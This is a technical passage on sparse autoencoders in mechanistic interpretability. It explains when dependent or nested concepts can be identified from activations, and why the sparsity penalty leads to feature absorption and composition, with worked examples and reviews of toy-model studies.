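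The case where the strengths vary together is more worrying. Suppose the child's strength scales with the parent's by the SynthSAEBench formula, and each is 1 or 3 with equal probability before the scaling. The covariance between the parent's strength and the child's final strength is then 1, and the variance of the child's final strength is 2.25. The recipe returns a_c + 0.44 a_p, which is 24 degrees too close to "city" if the atoms are perpendicular. This wrong description has only positive strengths and reconstructs the data perfectly. The only sign of the error is that the new strengths, though uncorrelated, are still dependent. The error is in the same direction as partial absorption, so an analyst could easily mistake one for the other.

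Nobody knows how often strengths are independent in a real language model. A passage that dwells on Paris would probably raise the strengths of both "city" and "capital", so the independence assumption could fail on ordinary text.

### Why training does not do this by itself

Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term of the usual loss measures dependence between latents. In the example with strengths 1 and 2, the true description has an average L1 of 3 on capital tokens. With λ = −0.25, the reconstruction is still perfect and the same latents are active, but the average L1 falls to about 2.67, after adjusting for unit-length decoder directions, and the two latents have a correlation of −0.24. A loss with an L1 penalty is therefore lower for the dependent description. For a TopK autoencoder with enough active latents, the loss is the same for both descriptions, because both reconstruct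 perfectly with two latents per capital.

Component analysis can also use an objective that adds up one component at a time. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, write it as the sum of the components' entropies, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. But component analysis considers only rotations of data with unit variance in every direction. Rotations leave the joint entropy unchanged, so under this constraint a lower sum means less dependence. A sparse autoencoder works without the constraint, so a lower penalty may simply mean that its latents divide the reconstruction differently. An analyst who wants to rely on independence has to check it separately, for instance by testing whether the strengths of two latents are independent on the tokens where both are active.

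### Conditions weaker than independence

Full independence is a strong assumption, and statisticians have worked out how far one can weaken it. Their results use cumulants, which extend covariance to products of more than two factors. For sources with mean 0, the third-order cumulant κ₁₂₃ is the average of z₁z₂z₃. A fourth-order cumulant is the average of a product of four sources, minus the value it would have for Gaussian sources with the same covariance. For uncorrelated sources with variance 1, this gives κ₁₁₁₁ = E(z₁⁴) − 3 and κ₁₁₂₂ = E(z₁²z₂²) − 1. The sources are independent if all mixed cumulants, meaning those that involve more than one source, are zero at every order.

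Mesters and Zwiernik show that the data determine every direction if, at some single order above two, all mixed cumulants are zero and at most one source has an unmixed cumulant of zero. This covers many cases in which two sources share a random factor τ. In the earlier example, where τ was 1 or 3, κ₁₁₂₂ is 41/25 − 1 = 0.64 after scaling, so the sources are dependent. But their mixed third-order cumulants are all zero, because each source is τ times a variable with mean zero that is independent of everything else. Third-order cumulants are therefore enough to determine the directions, unless two or more sources have a third cumulant of zero, as sources with symmetric distributions do.

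For symmetric sources, Mesters and Zwiernik have a second theorem. It allows mixed cumulants to be nonzero when each source appears an even number of times, as in κ₁₁₂₂, but needs an extra condition to tell the sources apart. With one shared factor τ, the condition is that the variables it multiplies have different fourth moments.

Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, go further and find what is in one sense the weakest condition of this type. They call sources pairwise mean independent if

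E(xᵢ | xⱼ) = E(xᵢ) for all i ≠ j

so that knowing one source never changes the expected value of another. It may still change the other's variance or anything else about it. At order four, the assumptions compare as follows, with i, j and k standing for different sources:

| Assumption | κᵢⱼⱼⱼ | κᵢᵢⱼⱼ | κᵢᵢⱼₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | zero | zero | zero |
| Mesters and Zwiernik's second theorem | zero | any value | zero |
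| Pairwise mean independence | zero | any value | any value |

Under pairwise mean independence, third-order cumulants determine all the directions if at most one source has a third cumulant of zero. Fourth-order cumulants also determine them if the sources' own fourth cumulants are all different.

Ribot and colleagues also show that if one of these conditions fails, so that the expected value of x₂ depends on x₁, then for typical sources a second set of axes meets all the remaining conditions at any given order. With two sources, we can see why by rotating an axis through the plane and recording the cumulant of the data along it. The condition κ₁₂₂₂ = 0 means that this cumulant is stationary when the axis points along the second source. But the cumulant always has a maximum and a minimum, so there are at least two candidates. Requiring κ₁₁₁₂ = 0 as well means that the cumulant must also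 be stationary along the perpendicular axis, which usually excludes the wrong candidates. Some atypical sources break the condition but have suitable cumulants at one order, so their directions are still identifiable.

These theorems are far from giving a usable method for language models. Ribot and colleagues tested an algorithm on a million artificial samples. In two dimensions it recovered dependent sources that standard component analysis got wrong. But the number of random starts it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² with the number of dimensions n, which makes it infeasible for activations with 768 dimensions. The theorems also assume that there are as many sources as dimensions, and Ribot and colleagues leave other cases open.

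### Random signs and nested supports

Sources with independent random signs meet the new condition, even if they are nested. Such a source has the form zᵢ = σᵢεᵢ, where σᵢ is its size and εᵢ is a fair sign, +1 or −1, independent of all the sizes and the other signs. The sizes may depend on each other in any way. Since εᵢ averages zero and is independent of the rest, the expected value of zᵢ is zero given any value of another source zⱼ. Ribot and colleagues give this proof for sizes above zero, and it works unchanged if some sizes are zero, as nesting requires. For example, "capital" may be active only when "city" is, but its sign is still unpredictable.

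In the running example with strengths of ±1, a source that is active with probability p has a fourth cumulant of 1/p − 3 after scaling to variance 1. This is 1 for "city" and 17 for "capital", so the condition on fourth cumulants lets us distinguish the nested pair. But "river" is exactly as frequent as "capital", so its fourth cumulant is also 17. If we rotate the axes for "capital" and "river" by 45 degrees, the new sources are again pairwise mean independent, so pairwise mean independence alone cannot reveal the mistake, however much data we have. The ambiguity disappears if "river" is active on 4% of tokens, which gives a fourth cumulant of 22, or if we also use the fact that "river" is independent of the other two. Sparsity would also rule out the rotation, since a token with "river" alone would need two active sources instead of one.

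Non-negative nested sources violate pairwise mean independence whatever their strengths are. If the parent is absent on some tokens and the child is present on others, the child's average strength is zero when the parent is absent but positive over all tokens. Subtracting the averages first does not remove this difference. Latents in the usual sparse autoencoder are never negative, so the theorems on relaxed independence do not apply to a dictionary's nested concepts across all tokens. They could still apply among capitals alone, where "city" is always active and only the strengths vary.

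### Recovering groups of sources

If no such condition holds, one can ask for less. Independent subspace analysis looks for groups of sources that are independent of each other, and allows any dependence within a group. Jean-François Cardoso proposed the model in 1998 under the name of multidimensional independent component analysis. In 2000 Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied the idea to natural images, using the length of an image's projection onto each subspace as a feature. With groups s₁ to s_m, the model is

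x = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A_m s_m

where each s is now a vector of several sources, and the columns of each A are the atoms of one group.

The question in this form has a trivial answer, because all sources can go into one group. Merging two of the independent groups also leaves the groups independent. Theis (2006), in *Towards a General Independent Subspace Analysis*, therefore introduced irreducible groups, which no linear change of coordinates can split into independent parts. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the decomposition into irreducible groups is unique, and Gutch and Theis (2012) returned to the problem in the journal paper *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*. With irreducible groups, the data determine the sizes of the groups as well as their subspaces.

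Gaussian sources again need separate treatment, because two independent Gaussians can be rotated into each other even though they are two irreducible groups of size one. One can first separate out the non-Gaussian part of the data. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011) prove in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* that this part is unique exactly when it is the smallest subspace containing all the non-Gaussian structure.

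"City" and "capital" form an irreducible group. If both have strength 1 when active, their joint values are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and any linear change of coordinates still leaves three points. Two independent variables that each take at least two values have at least four combinations, so the three points cannot come from independent parts. "River" is a group of its own, so independent subspace analysis would return the direction of "river" and the plane of "city" and "capital".

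Independence between groups does not determine the order of the groups or the coordinates within each one. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace the first group's directions A₁ with A₁M and its coordinates s₁ with M⁻¹s₁ without changing the activations or the independence between groups. If we require each group's coordinates to be uncorrelated with unit variance, M must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The analyst would need other knowledge to choose among these.

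Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, connect the two approaches. In their model, every cumulant that mixes sources from different groups is zero. They show that the cumulants of a single order determine the sources up to reordering the groups and rotating within each, provided each block of the mixing matrix is either zero or has full rank. If the groups also satisfy the conditions of Mesters and Zwiernik's second theorem, only the order and signs of the sources remain undetermined, so every direction is fixed. The condition on blocks excludes cases like one Garrote-López and Stephenson found by computer algebra and simulation, with a group of two sources and a group of one, where some rotations mix the groups but preserve the zeros at order three. Independence between groups, which the uniqueness results assume, is a stronger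 requirement than zeros at a single order because it involves all orders.

The same pattern appears when sources mix nonlinearly. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) considers data with some independent sources and others that may depend on each other but change with a known variable, such as the domain a sample comes from. Under several further assumptions, the independent sources can be recovered individually, but the dependent ones only as a block, up to an invertible map. Each independent source must have a set of observed variables that share only that source. This condition is very similar to the singleton intersection property, with observed variables in place of inputs.

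### A ring in a plane

The simplest group with no preferred directions is a ring. Let θ be an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, and let the two sources be

s₁ = √2 cos θ and s₂ = √2 sin θ.

The variables s₁ and s₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is zero. But they are strongly dependent, because s₁² + s₂² = 2, so s₁ determines s₂ up to sign. They are also pairwise mean independent, because given s₁, the two possible values of s₂ are equally likely and average to zero.

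Turning the axes by any angle φ replaces θ with θ − φ, which is also uniform. The new sources therefore have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so no statistic of the data, of any order, can distinguish one pair of axes from another. The cumulant conditions fail because both third cumulants are zero and both fourth cumulants are 3/2 − 3 = −1.5. The ring is also irreducible, because a linear map turns it into an ellipse, and two independent variables never fill just the outline of an ellipse. The data therefore determine the plane but no directions within it.

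The nested pair also had a free direction within a fixed plane, but only the child's direction was free, because the tokens with "city" alone fix the parent's. On the ring, inputs don't gather along any line, so the data don't determine any single axis. Independent subspace analysis by itself treats both cases alike because it uses only independence between groups. It would not use the tokens about Lyon, which are the most informative ones for "city".

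A sparse dictionary trained on a ring will still return specific directions. If its latents are non-negative, it can spread several directions around the circle and reconstruct each point from the nearest one or two. Rotating all of these directions together leaves the average loss unchanged, so their positions depend on the random initialization or on chance variation in the sample.

### Component analysis first, grouping afterwards

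Searching directly for independent groups is difficult because it requires estimating the dependence among many variables at once. Cardoso noticed that one can instead run ordinary component analysis as if all the sources were independent, then sort the resulting components into groups. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, explain why this might work. The dependence between groups equals the dependence among all components minus the dependence within the groups. Component analysis reduces the dependence among all components, and good sorting makes the dependence within groups large. Doing these steps one after the other often gives the best overall result, but isn't guaranteed to.

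Szabó and colleagues prove that it does under a condition on each group. Let u₁, …, u_L be the sources of a group, let H be entropy, and let w be any list of weights whose squares sum to 1. The condition is

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_L u_L) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_L²H(u_L)

which means that no mixture within the group is more concentrated than the weighted average of the sources. The true sources are then among the best solutions of ordinary component analysis, and only the sorting remains. The ring meets the condition with equality, because its projection has the same distribution on every line. Component analysis on a ring will return an arbitrary pair of axes, but the pair spans the right plane, and sorting puts the two together. The theorem also covers all groups with elliptical symmetry and two-dimensional groups that look the same after a quarter turn.

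Concepts in text fit the theorem less well because it assumes continuous variables, whereas a sparse source is exactly zero on most tokens. Póczos and colleagues add that there is no proof for general sources, although several algorithms use the shortcut successfully. In their simulation, a 30-dimensional space was made up of ten hidden groups with two to five dimensions each. Their algorithm recovered the groups from 30,000 samples without using the group sizes as input. They also ran it on 4,800 computer-generated faces, where it found four groups of components that corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the profile and the eyes.

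Their sorting step estimates the dependence between every pair of components and then looks for clusters. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) also avoids trying every possible grouping. However, a method that checks only pairs can miss dependence among three or more components. If z₁ and z₂ are independent fair signs and z₃ = z₁z₂, every two of the three are independent, but any two determine the third, so the method would split this group into three. The latents of a sparse autoencoder were also never trained to be independent, so sorting them is a heuristic even where the theorem's condition on the sources holds.

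### Days of the week

Language models contain something like the ring. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be decomposed into lower-dimensional features that are either independent or never occur together. Independent subspace analysis uses only the independence condition, but the second condition matters for sparse concepts. "Dog" and "bird", applied to one animal, are never both active, so they are dependent and form an irreducible group in the older sense. But each is sometimes active alone, which determines both directions, and it would be odd to call the pair a single two-dimensional concept. The newer definition counts the pair as reducible because the two never occur together.

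Engels and colleagues built a test for irreducible features using sparse autoencoders and applied it to GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Among the features it found automatically were circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that require counting forward from a day or month and wrapping around at the end, such as which day comes four days after Friday. The circles are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the autoencoder. They also fit a continuous notion of time, with positions between the named days.

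If the seven days of the week are equally frequent and evenly spaced on a circle, their distribution repeats only after a turn of 360/7, or about 51 degrees, so in principle the data distinguish most rotations, unlike data from a uniform ring. But the averages of all products of up to six coordinates are the same as for the uniform ring. The first difference appears in products of seven coordinates, or of twelve for twelve evenly spaced months. Methods based on third- or fourth-order cumulants would therefore find no preferred axes.

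A sparse dictionary can avoid this by giving each day its own latent. If the activations consist of seven separate points, the data determine the direction of each latent, because a latent that is active alone has to point at its day. The data still do not determine a pair of axes for the plane, and examining the seven latents one at a time does not show that Sunday is next to Monday.

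## What the sparsity objective selects: absorption and composition

For nested concepts, the child direction can vary over a range while the dictionary still reconstructs the activations exactly. The training losses of these dictionaries therefore differ only in the sparsity term, which is lowest for the dictionary that needs the least latent activity. That dictionary often does not have the true atoms.

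### The cost of a capital

We assume that "city" and "capital" from the running example have perpendicular atoms and strength 1 whenever they are active. We leave out "river" for now because it would add the same 0.05 to every total below. With separate atoms, one latent is active on the 20% of tokens about ordinary cities and two are active on the 5% about capitals, for an average of 0.20 + 2 · 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per token. With full absorption, only one latent is active on either kind of token, and the average falls to 0.25.

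L1 falls by less because decoder directions must have length 1. The sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length √2, so the absorbed latent needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41 on capitals. The average L1 falls from 0.30 with separate atoms to 0.20 + 0.05 · 1.41 = 0.27.

To cover the cases in between, let the child's latent point along "capital" plus δ times "city", and let the parent's latent have strength 1 − δ on capitals. This is the identity from the discussion of nesting, with δ in place of −λ. From here on, λ again means the weight of the sparsity penalty.

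| δ | Child's direction, before rescaling | Active latents per token | L1 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0 (true atoms) | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1 (full absorption) | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The number of active latents stays the same until absorption is complete, but L1 falls at every step. An L1 penalty therefore pushes training gradually towards absorption from any starting point in the table.

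No exact reconstruction has a lower L1 than the one in the last row. If decoder directions have length 1, a token's latent strengths must add up to at least the length of its activation, because a path made of several segments is never shorter than the straight line between its ends. The sum equals that length only if a single latent points along the activation, and the absorbed dictionary has such a latent for both kinds of token. This argument doesn't depend on the angle between the atoms, so absorption lowers L1 for any nested pair with equal, constant strengths unless the two atoms point the same way.

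Absorption also needs no extra latents. Two nested concepts produce two kinds of nonzero activation, the parent alone and the parent with the child, so two latents can cover one kind each. Similarly, the chain "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns" produces three supports, and three absorbed latents can represent each support with one active latent. With a separate atom for each concept, hash browns would need three active latents.

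### The proof and the first experiment

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the phenomenon its name and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof includes the encoder, which the count above left out. With a_p and a_c for the atoms of parent and child, they consider this family of autoencoders:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
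| parent | a_p − δa_c | a_p |
| child | a_c | a_c + δa_p |

For an ordinary city, the activation is a_p. Its dot products with the two encoder directions are 1 and 0, and the decoder returns a_p. For a capital, the dot products are 1 − δ and 1, which are the strengths the nested identity requires, so the decoder returns a_p + a_c.

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. If p₁₀ is the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ the probability of both, the average L1 is p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ). This falls at the rate p₁₁ as δ increases, so the loss is lowest at δ = 1 for any positive penalty. In the running example, the average L1 falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1.

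This overstates the saving, because the proof allows the child's decoder direction to have length √(1 + δ²). If that direction has unit length, the saving is 0.03, as in the first table. The proof compares only autoencoders within this one family, but the argument about path lengths covers every exact reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether training reaches this solution. They generated activations from four perpendicular atoms in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. The first source was active 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. An autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four atoms when the sources were independent. Next they made the second source active only when the first was, still 5% of the time. The second latent's decoder then pointed along the sum of the first two atoms. The first latent kept the correct decoder direction but did not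 activate when the second source was active. The latents for the two independent sources did not change. Since the frequencies were the same in both runs, the nesting must have caused the difference.

Dorrell derives a condition that leads to the same conclusion without assuming anything about how the data arose. Every local optimum of the L1 objective must meet it, provided that the encoder always finds the best code. For two latents, the condition uses the second latent's strength on each token where the first is inactive, normalized by subtracting its overall average and dividing by that average. The normalized strength is −1 when the second latent is also inactive. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie between the smallest and largest normalized strengths on these tokens.

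With separate atoms, "capital" is never active when "city" is inactive. The only recorded value is −1, so the two directions would need a cosine similarity of 1. Perpendicular atoms have a cosine similarity of 0, so the true dictionary is not even a local optimum. After absorption, the "capital city" latent is active on some tokens where the "city" latent is not, so the recorded values run from −1 to 19, a range that includes the required value of −0.71. The condition also holds with the roles of the two latents exchanged. In Dorrell's summary, no optimal latent is active only when another is, so an optimal dictionary cannot preserve a hierarchy and has to turn parent and child into alternatives.

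The same reasoning explains feature splitting, in which a concept with one latent in a narrow dictionary has several more specific ones in a wide dictionary. Dorrell's example is text in base64, an encoding of data as letters and digits, for which wider dictionaries learned separate latents such as "digits in base64" and "letters in base64". If each base64 token activates exactly one of these latents, and all of them absorb the general direction, no tokens remain for a general "base64" latent, and training can use that latent for something else. In the city example, the parent's latent remains after absorption only because some cities are neither capitals nor anything else that has its own latent.

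### Partial absorption

Real strengths vary, and a single absorbed latent can only reproduce "city" and "capital" in a fixed ratio. Chanin and colleagues repeated the nested experiment with small variations in the parent's strength. Some of the results were:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
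| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit δ ≈ 0.78. The child's latent then has strength √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27, and the parent's latent supplies the remainder, which is 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 in the second row and 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the child's latent adds slightly too much "city". The parent's latent cannot go below zero to correct this, so it stays at zero and a small error remains.

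How far δ can rise without error depends on how weak the parent can be relative to the child. If there is no positive lower limit, as Peng and colleagues assume, a weak penalty should leave δ close to zero and the child's direction close to its atom, because a negative δ raises L1. If the parent is always at least 0.78 times as strong as the child, δ can reach 0.78 without error. An L1 penalty can therefore give nearly correct directions for one nested pair and badly wrong ones for another in the same dictionary.

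Absorption is similarly limited when the child sometimes occurs without its parent. Chanin and colleagues let this happen 5% of the time. When both were active, the parent's latent had strength 0.67 instead of 1 and the child's had 1.05, which fits δ ≈ 0.32. When the child occurred alone, its latent wrongly added some of the parent's direction. For small δ, the squared error on these exceptions grows with δ², while the L1 saving on all other tokens grows with δ. The saving is therefore larger at first, so even a weak L1 penalty produces some absorption. The same group later made the penalty four times as strong in a similar run, and the parent's latent did not activate at all on inputs with both sources.

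The earlier conclusion that the TopK objective favors neither description of a nested pair holds only if the autoencoder has active latents to spare. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which allows an average of k active latents per input and has no L1 penalty. They set k = 2 and used twelve sources. Ten were independent and active 15% of the time, the parent was active 40% of the time, and the child was active on 60% of the parent's inputs. Separate atoms need an average of 10 · 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 active latents, which exceeds the limit. Absorption lowers the average to 1.90, which allows exact reconstruction within the limit, and the trained autoencoder did absorb the parent.

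The same group prevented absorption in these toy models by forcing each latent to use one direction for both encoding and decoding. In the absorbed solution, the parent's encoder direction subtracts the child's atom but its decoder direction does not. With a shared direction, a latent along "capital city" also responds to ordinary cities, with a dot product of 0.71, and a latent along "city" responds to every capital, so the two can't divide the tokens between them as easily. The autoencoder with shared directions recovered the atoms of the nested pair. It also recovered the atoms of ten sources in nine dimensions, but with some reconstruction error. These experiments did not include a language model. Sharing directions restricts which codes the encoder can compute, but the sparsity term still favours absorption.

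### Composed concepts

Sparsity also favours merging independent concepts if the dictionary is wide enough. In the running example, "city" and "river" are independent, but 1% of tokens contain both and nothing else. A dictionary with five latents can give each of the five nonzero supports its own direction, including one for "city with river". Counting "river", the average number of active latents falls from 0.30 under absorption to 0.2875, and L1 falls from 0.321 to 0.313.

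In the usual example, each object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and all strengths are 1.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | L1 per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2.00 |
| combinations, such as "red square" | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The composed dictionary is sparser by both measures, even though colour and shape are independent. It uses three extra latents here. With n colours and n shapes, it needs n² latents instead of 2n, so with 100 of each it would need 10,000 instead of 200.

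Whether a latent should represent a combination of concepts depends on what else it could represent. Let λ = 0.1. Each time a concept without a latent occurs with strength 1, it leaves a squared error of 1. A new latent removes this error and adds 0.1 to the penalty, for a gain of 0.9. A latent for a pair that two others already cover gains only 0.1 · (2 − 1.41) = 0.059 each time the pair occurs. The pair would have to be about 15 times as frequent as the missing concept to justify the latent. A dictionary that allocated latents this way would cover most individual concepts before any but the most common pairs. With a stronger penalty, it would start composing pairs earlier.

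With exactly six latents, the dictionary cannot represent all nine combinations separately, but the L1 penalty still doesn't lead to the true atoms. When every strength is 1, adding any vector v to all colours and subtracting it from all shapes fits the data equally well, so the penalty alone determines v. With the constant vector b fixed at zero, L1 is smallest when v is half of the average shape minus half of the average colour. This v lowers L1 from 2 to 1.83 and puts each of the six decoder directions about 24 degrees away from its atom.

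Composition is less favourable when the concepts' strengths vary separately. If colour and shape have independent strengths, spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single latent for "red square" can only reproduce equal amounts of both, which leaves an average squared error of 0.083. Its average L1 is 0.71, compared with 1.00 for separate atoms, so composition with one active latent has the lower loss only if λ is above about 0.28. A dictionary with 15 latents, six simple and nine composed, can reconstruct everything exactly. It uses "red square" for the amount that the two strengths share and "red" or "square" for the rest. Its average L1 is 0.80, so an L1 penalty still favours it over the simple dictionary. An L0 penalty does not, because it needs two active latents almost every time, as many as the simple dictionary.

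### A toy model with four features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) studied the smallest version of this problem, with two sets of two features. Each input had one feature from each set. A small network first learned to compress the four features into two dimensions. It stored the two members of each set in opposite directions, with one set on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis. Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on these two-dimensional activations.

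In their first dataset, the two features on an input always had equal strength. The activations therefore lay on the diagonals, and nearly all the learned directions pointed along them, whatever the learning rate and penalty. We can learn little about sparse autoencoders from this result, because nothing in the data indicates the axes. In the discussion under the post, a reader objected to how the dataset was built, and one of the team agreed that its true features were not the ones they had intended.

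The second dataset, with independent strengths, is more informative because its axes correspond to quantities that vary separately. The autoencoders found the diagonals even more consistently, because the diagonals have a lower average L1, assuming the axes are perpendicular and the strengths x and y are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Latents along the axes have an L1 of x + y, which averages 1.00. Latents along the diagonals also reconstruct every point exactly, but their L1 is √2 times the larger of x and y, which averages 0.94. The preference for the diagonals depends on using L1, since both dictionaries have two active latents on almost every input and L0 would not separate them.

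Anders and colleagues next let 75% of the inputs contain a single feature. The same calculation now gives 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so a weak L1 penalty should favour the true features. Training recovered the true features more often than before, but not reliably at any setting. The remaining failures probably come from the training process, since the objective no longer explains them.

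They also tried penalising the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which others had proposed as a remedy. This didn't help, because the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four half-axes, and a penalty on angles cannot favour either set. When they penalised the absolute value of the cosine similarity, some directions collapsed onto each other.

### When a parent replaces its children

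So far, the sparsity term has favoured specific latents over general ones. It can do the opposite when several children of one parent are active together. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when one general latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than several specific ones. It also calls this "absorption", although the effect is the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a third sense.

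| Source | Meaning of "absorption" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | the child's latent takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's latent is silent on the child's inputs | "fruit" is silent on "apple" |
| Zhang and colleagues | one parent atom replaces the atoms of its children | "fruit" stands for "apple", "banana" and "pear" |
| Tang and colleagues | one latent responds to two or more concepts, each presented alone | one latent for "apple" and "Prague" |

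The first meaning is the usual one, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also uses it. Outside this comparison, the text uses only this meaning.

Zhang and colleagues give each child the atom v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is a direction specific to the child, and α measures how much the children differ. All these directions are perpendicular unit vectors. If k children are active, the activation is

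x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k).

The cost is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. With one latent per child there is no error and the cost is λk. With a single latent along v, the cost is λ plus the squared length of everything specific to the children, which is α²k. The parent is at least as cheap if

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. With only one active child, the sparsity objective never selects the parent.

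The child atoms in this comparison already contain the parent's direction, so they have absorbed it in the usual sense. A dictionary with separate atoms for v and each rᵢ would need k + 1 active latents for an exact reconstruction, one more than the child atoms need, so it always scores worse under this objective. The threshold therefore determines which of two dictionaries is selected, and neither contains the original hierarchy.

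The model also assumes that every active child contributes its own copy of v, as might happen in a list of fruits. This assumption fails for "city", since Lisbon is both a capital and a port but only one city. If "capital" and "port" had both absorbed "city", the reconstruction would contain "city" twice, and no latent could subtract the extra copy. Absorption in the usual sense therefore works best when a concept's children are mutually exclusive.

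Zhang and colleagues generated synthetic data for 30 combinations of family size and α² and compared the two costs on each sample. The penalty at which the parent had the lower cost on half of the samples was within about 5% of the formula's value in every case. But the formula comes from comparing the same two costs, so this mainly confirms that a typical value of k can replace the whole distribution. Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test, and they switched at the predicted sparsity, to within one active latent, in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions were all families of 16, where the dictionaries kept a parent atom alongside some child-specific directions.

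The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested published dictionaries for Pythia-160M on families of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database that lists which words are kinds of others. In a preregistered test, they predicted that families with a higher threshold would rely less on one shared latent, and set a correlation of −0.6 or lower as the criterion. They found +0.41, the opposite sign, and traced much of it to family size. They then used the same 50 families to develop another measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's decoder directions match the parent with how closely they match the children. They applied this measure unchanged to new families and found correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce these values.

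The new families make it unlikely that the correlation arose by chance, but it may not come from the trade-off in the formula. Children that differ little from each other have a low threshold, and they would also share a strong common direction in almost any dictionary. Zhang and colleagues also had to choose a different version of the measure for each layer. When they added directions to the model's activations at layer 6, a parent direction and a child direction raised the output for the parent category by the same amount, so the experiment could not distinguish the two within the family's subspace.

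### The optimum and the trained dictionary

The calculations above show which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may stop at a different one, and researchers disagree about which failures come from the objective and which from training. Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption lowers the loss, while Tang and colleagues attribute it to local minima where training gets stuck. Tang and colleagues prove that under extreme sparsity, the loss is lowest when the dictionary perfectly reconstructs every concept that occurs alone. This is compatible with absorption lowering the loss, because the proof weights each concept by how often it occurs without any other. "Capital" never occurs alone, so its weight is zero and the theorem doesn't constrain its direction. In the local minima that Tang and colleagues describe, one latent serves several unrelated concepts while other latents stay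 unused. Restarting the unused latents can help with that, but it would not remove the incentive to absorb a nested concept.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) divides the failures differently. It considers how much of the activation that a dictionary has not yet explained projects onto a candidate direction above the sparsity threshold. In this analysis, merging and splitting follow from the objective, while absorption and differences between random seeds come from selecting directions one after another, because each selected direction changes what remains to be explained.

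In the running example, the order in which latents are learned could matter. Suppose training fitted one latent at a time and never revised it. If "city" came first, the unexplained part of each capital would point along "capital", and the next latent would find the true atom. If "capital city" came first, it would explain capitals completely, and a later "city" latent would be needed only for other cities. In an ordinary autoencoder, all latents keep changing together, so an L1 penalty can still pull a correct pair towards absorption after it has been learned. The order of learning may affect how quickly a dictionary reaches absorption, or whether it does, but absorption lowers the L1 penalty in either case.

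The ICML paper also distinguishes recovering a concept's direction from recovering its activation pattern, and finds that in general neither implies the other. In absorption, the "city" latent has the correct direction but is inactive on capitals, while the "capital" latent is active on exactly the right tokens but has the wrong direction. An analyst who checks only direction or only activation would wrongly accept one of the latents. The two kinds of recovery coincide under special conditions, such as when inputs with a single active concept dominate.

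*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the clearest case of training that ends far from the predicted optimum. The experiment used 256 sources in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight active per input. The share of sources in nested pairs ranged from none to all. Lionel Levine proved that the best dictionary for a single nested pair has one atom on the parent and one on the sum of parent and child, which is full absorption. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty under a strict protocol and another 3,300 with a faster optimiser. None of them recovered all the atoms, and none contained a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair.

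In the 200 main runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical atom had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent. On an average input, between 23% and 48% of the latents were active, 10 to 28 times the true share. Doubling the training made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. The amount of nesting mattered little, and the autoencoders failed even when all the sources were independent.

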